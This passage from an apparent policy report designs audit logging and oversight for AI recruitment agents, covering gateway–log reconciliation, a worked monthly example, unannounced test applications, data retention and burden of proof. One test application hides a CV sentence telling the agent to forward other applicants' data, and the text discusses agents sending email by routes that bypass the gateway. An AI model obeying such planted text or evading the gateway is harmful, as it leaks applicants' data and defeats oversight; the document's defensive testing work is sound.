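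Kühlewind and Birkholz focus mainly on agents that hire other firms' agents. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and has no way to tell which agent was at fault. They propose that each party keep its own record, with a shared identifier linking the records. A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, for what, and until when.

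Suppose the recruitment agent asks a screening firm's agent to verify applicants' qualifications. The screening firm also logs these requests, which makes it the second writer. If the company's log lists 200 requests and the screening firm's lists 203, somebody may be using the company's credentials. Neither log shows what the screening firm's agent did next, such as emailing a university, so the screening firm has to reconcile its agent's actions itself and share the results.

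*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone should be able to trace every consequential action to a person and check that it stayed within what that person delegated. A shared identifier makes this easier, but it also lets every firm in the chain track the applicant. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of names at each company's boundary with an identifier that means nothing to outsiders.

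Cost is a serious objection for small companies. Suppose a firm of 30 people uses a purchased agent for 25 applications a month, or about 125 actions. The reconciliation costs little, because a script can compare such short lists in a moment, and running it once a week would be enough. If the agent's vendor supplies the script, someone should first test it on a list with a known gap, since the vendor would be checking its own harness.

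Separating duties is harder for a firm with one IT employee. Storing records online where nobody can delete them before a set date solves part of the problem. The firm also can't reasonably process 20 test applications a month when it receives only 25 real ones. The law could let the vendor pay for 20 tests a month spread across all its customers. With 100 customers, each would be tested about once every five months. That is enough to find a fault in the product, but not a wrong setting at one customer.

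### One month's reconciliation

In November the company receives about 8,000 applications, and the gateway's list has 40,000 actions and attempts. A script pairs each one with a log entry that has the same call ID, then compares the recipient and the fingerprint of the text. It also searches a few minutes either side of midnight, so that an email sent at 23:59:59 and logged at 00:00:01 doesn't count as two differences.

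| | Gateway's list | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40,000 | 39,991 |
| Matched | 39,988 | 39,988 |
| Unmatched | 12 | 3 |

The totals differ by 9, but there are 15 differences: 12 actions without an entry and 3 entries without an action. Comparing only the totals understates the problem because each false entry offsets one missing entry. With 12 of each, the totals would have matched.

An auditor who tested a random sample of 25 gateway actions would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. The chance that none of the 25 is among the 12 is

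(39,988 / 40,000) × (39,987 / 39,999) × … × (39,964 / 39,976) ≈ 99.25%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12, the auditor would have to test about 8,800 actions.

The investigation finds these causes:

- Seven actions took place on November 9, when the log's disk was full for four minutes and the harness carried on without logging. Three of them were rejection emails, and the approval software holds a recruiter's approval for each.
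- An engineer sent four emails by hand with the agent's credentials. The gateway's record of the sending program shows that they didn't come from the harness.
- One rejection email has no entry, no approval and no known cause.
- The three extra entries are emails that the harness logged as sent just before its connection to the gateway dropped. Three applicants whom the company believed it had informed have heard nothing.

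Even without the engineer's four emails, eight actions lack an entry. Clause 10 allows four missing entries in a month with 40,000 actions, so the company has to report to the authority. The company also sends the three missing emails, revokes the engineer's access to the account and reopens the application that was rejected without approval.

Because the comparison ran daily, the company discovered the full disk on November 10. If the comparison had run monthly, the disk could have filled up repeatedly for three more weeks.

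Two repairs would prevent most of these faults. The gateway could refuse any email that has no log entry yet, which resembles Kainan and Hershman's proposal to block software changes that lack a valid record. The gateway could also check for the approval directly, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, instead of relying on the harness. A fault in the log or the approval software would then stop all emails, but for rejections, a delay of an hour is clearly better than an unrecorded decision.

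### Unannounced applications and timed retrieval

Daily matching can't detect an email that bypassed both the log and the gateway, but the tester can, because the test applications use email addresses the tester controls. If a rejection arrives in one of those mailboxes and the gateway has no record of it, the agent has another way to send email.

Suppose 5% of emails bypass the gateway. With 20 test applications a month, the tester would have about a 95% chance of receiving at least one such email within three months. The tests would be nearly useless for finding faults as rare as the 12 unlogged actions, so the company needs the daily matching too.

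The tester varies the applications to trigger different controls. One applicant mentions an illness, another used to work for the company, and a third hides a sentence in the CV telling the agent to forward other people's applications. An application may not trigger the filter, because the model may write a harmless draft. The tester can check the filter more reliably on a copy of the agent, by giving it a forbidden draft directly.

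Experience with health-record software gives reasons both for and against telling developers about a test in advance. Clause 9 therefore works best if the types of application and the pass marks are public, and the names, texts and dates stay secret until each test is over. Before each round, the tester gives the auditor a sealed list of the applications, so that the company can't dismiss a missing record by denying that the application existed.

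Recruiters will spend some time on fictitious applicants, but twenty applications out of 8,000 are a small burden. The tester can withdraw any that reach the interview stage.

The timed retrieval tests whether old records are still usable. The tester picks ten applications decided 11 months ago and ten decided 23 months ago from the gateway's lists. The company has two working days to produce the entries for all 20. In that time it must also produce the application, the email and the prompt for each of the more recent ten. Someone outside the company then tries to work out from the files who approved each rejection and what text that person saw.

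Ten successful retrievals are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, so the test can show that an archive is badly broken but not that it is nearly perfect. A script can check the entries in bulk, so the tester should look for problems a script would miss, such as a file format that nobody can open any more.

### How long to keep applicants' data

The start of the retention period can matter as much as its length. Suppose the agent scores an application on January 10 and the company rejects the applicant on May 20. If a six-month period runs from the date of the entry, the company can delete the score on July 10, only seven weeks after the applicant learns of the rejection. Under clause 7, the period starts on May 20. The alternative starting point, when the vacancy closes, prevents a company that never makes a decision from keeping the data forever.

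Under the 2021 US logging order, agencies struggled to store detailed logs for 30 months, which favors keeping them for less time, but sub-postmasters in the Horizon case needed detailed records that were years old. Storage is cheap for the recruitment agent. If an entry takes up 2 kilobytes, 24 months of entries fill only about 2 gigabytes, so the reason to delete detail early is privacy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. A rejected applicant may reasonably object to the company keeping their CV and a note about their illness for a year just so that an auditor can check a log. The case for keeping the data is that the applicant may not suspect discrimination until months later, and that the records may be evidence for somebody else. For example, a 58-year-old who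 alleges age bias needs to know how the agent scored younger applicants. Erasing those applicants' data on request would destroy that evidence.

Clause 7 therefore divides the data into three parts. The entries contain an applicant number, the score, the times, the approval and fingerprints of the texts. The company keeps the texts in a separate store and deletes them after 12 months. Only a few people can open the third part, a table that links applicant numbers to names. Deleting a text doesn't break the hash chain, because the chain covers only the entries.

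A stricter version of NIST's AU-3, listed by The Aerospace Corporation, limits the personal data in logs to items that a privacy risk assessment has identified. The internet engineers Kühlewind and Birkholz want logs to be able to refer to tool results and conversations by fingerprint, with the content stored elsewhere. But a fingerprint of a short or predictable text needs extra protection, because anyone who suspects that it represents a certain email address can compute that address's fingerprint and compare the two. Adding a secret random number to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

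These measures reduce the conflict with data protection but don't remove it, because numbered records are still personal data while somebody can link them to a name. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. A statutory retention period would therefore give the company a much firmer basis for refusing an erasure request than its own policy would. The periods of 12 and 24 months are placeholders. A legislature should base them on the time limit for discrimination claims, plus some time for a claim to reach the company.

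### Who bears the risk of a missing record

Zhao and colleagues ask who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. Clause 10 puts it on the company in civil disputes, because only the company could have prevented the gap. The company can still win with other evidence. It can produce the approvals for the three rejection emails of November 9, but not for the email with no known cause, so a court would assume that nobody approved that email.

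This assumption must never count against an individual employee. If an approval is missing, m.ortiz should not have to prove that they gave it. The sub-postmasters were in a similar position when they faced shortfalls they could not explain. Clause 10 leaves the ordinary rules of proof in place for individuals and for criminal trials.

A company that looks hard for missing entries will find more of them, so fining it for each one would discourage it from looking. An authority could waive the fine for missing entries that the company found and reported itself, and impose a heavy one if the tester found an entry missing that the company had overlooked or concealed. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is as arbitrary as the retention periods, but a fixed limit is better than leaving each auditor to invent one.

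### A test for each clause

The procedures follow the pattern of NIST's assessment guide, with the population and the deviation added.

| Clause | Population | Procedure | Evidence | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Events | Every tool and every control that can block it | Trigger each one in a copy of the agent | The tester's notes and the new entries | An event without an entry |
| 2. Fields | Every matched pair in the month | Check by script that each field has a value, and compare recipient and text with the gateway's record | The script's output | An empty field or a difference |
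| 3. Second writer | Every type of action and every route out of the agent's server | Try to send a test email by another route | The result of each attempt | A route that works |
| 4. Access | Every account with rights over either record | Try to edit a dummy entry; have an administrator make ten known changes | Refused attempts; the log of changes | A successful edit, or a known change that the log lacks |
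| 5. Reconciliation | Every working day in the period | Run the match again from the original lists | The company's dated results and the new ones | A day without results, or a difference the company missed |
| 6. Changes | Every configuration number in the log, and every change in the software's release history | Look for an earlier approval by a second person; recompute the current fingerprint | Approvals and fingerprints | A configuration that nobody approved |
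| 7. Retention | Every application decided in the past 24 months, from the gateway's lists | Timed retrieval of 20 | The files and the time they took | A late, missing or unreadable file |
| 8. Disclosure | Every request, from the authority's own list and the company's incoming mail | Compare the dates, and check each reply against both records | Requests and replies | A late or incomplete reply |
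| 9. Tests | Every month in the period | Compare the sealed lists with both records and the tester's mailboxes | The lists, entries and emails | A month without tests, or a test the company knew about |
| 10. Missing records | Every gap found under the other clauses | Trace each gap to a cause and, above the limit, to a report | Investigations and reports | A gap without an investigation, or a report the company didn't send |

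### Law, standard or contract

The law should contain the rules that have to apply to people who never signed a contract. An applicant has no contract with the company about its logs, so legislation has to set out the right to see entries, the burden of proof and the retention period. It also has to require the company to log every action, and to require the second writer, the daily matching and the independent tests, because a company might opt out of these if it could. Clauses 4 and 6 need only one sentence each in the law, stating that nobody may alter the records of their own work and that nobody may change the agent alone.

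Details that will change with technology are better in a standard, such as the schedule of fields, the file format, how far two clocks may differ, the rules for pairing entries, and the steps of each test. A standard could also require different second writers for different kinds of agent. It should be free to read, unlike the draft standards for the EU AI Act, because applicants and their lawyers need to know what a complete entry looks like.

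The company should set out its arrangements with particular suppliers in contracts. The model's vendor needs to give notice of new versions and report which version answered each request. The screening firm needs to keep its half of the delegation record for as long as the company keeps its half. If an outside firm runs the gateway, the contract should let the auditor obtain the list directly from that firm. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it.

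A small employer can ask a large model vendor these questions but can rarely insist on answers, because it has little bargaining power. The law would therefore have to require vendors to offer such terms, much as Article 25(4) of the AI Act already requires suppliers to agree with providers on technical access.
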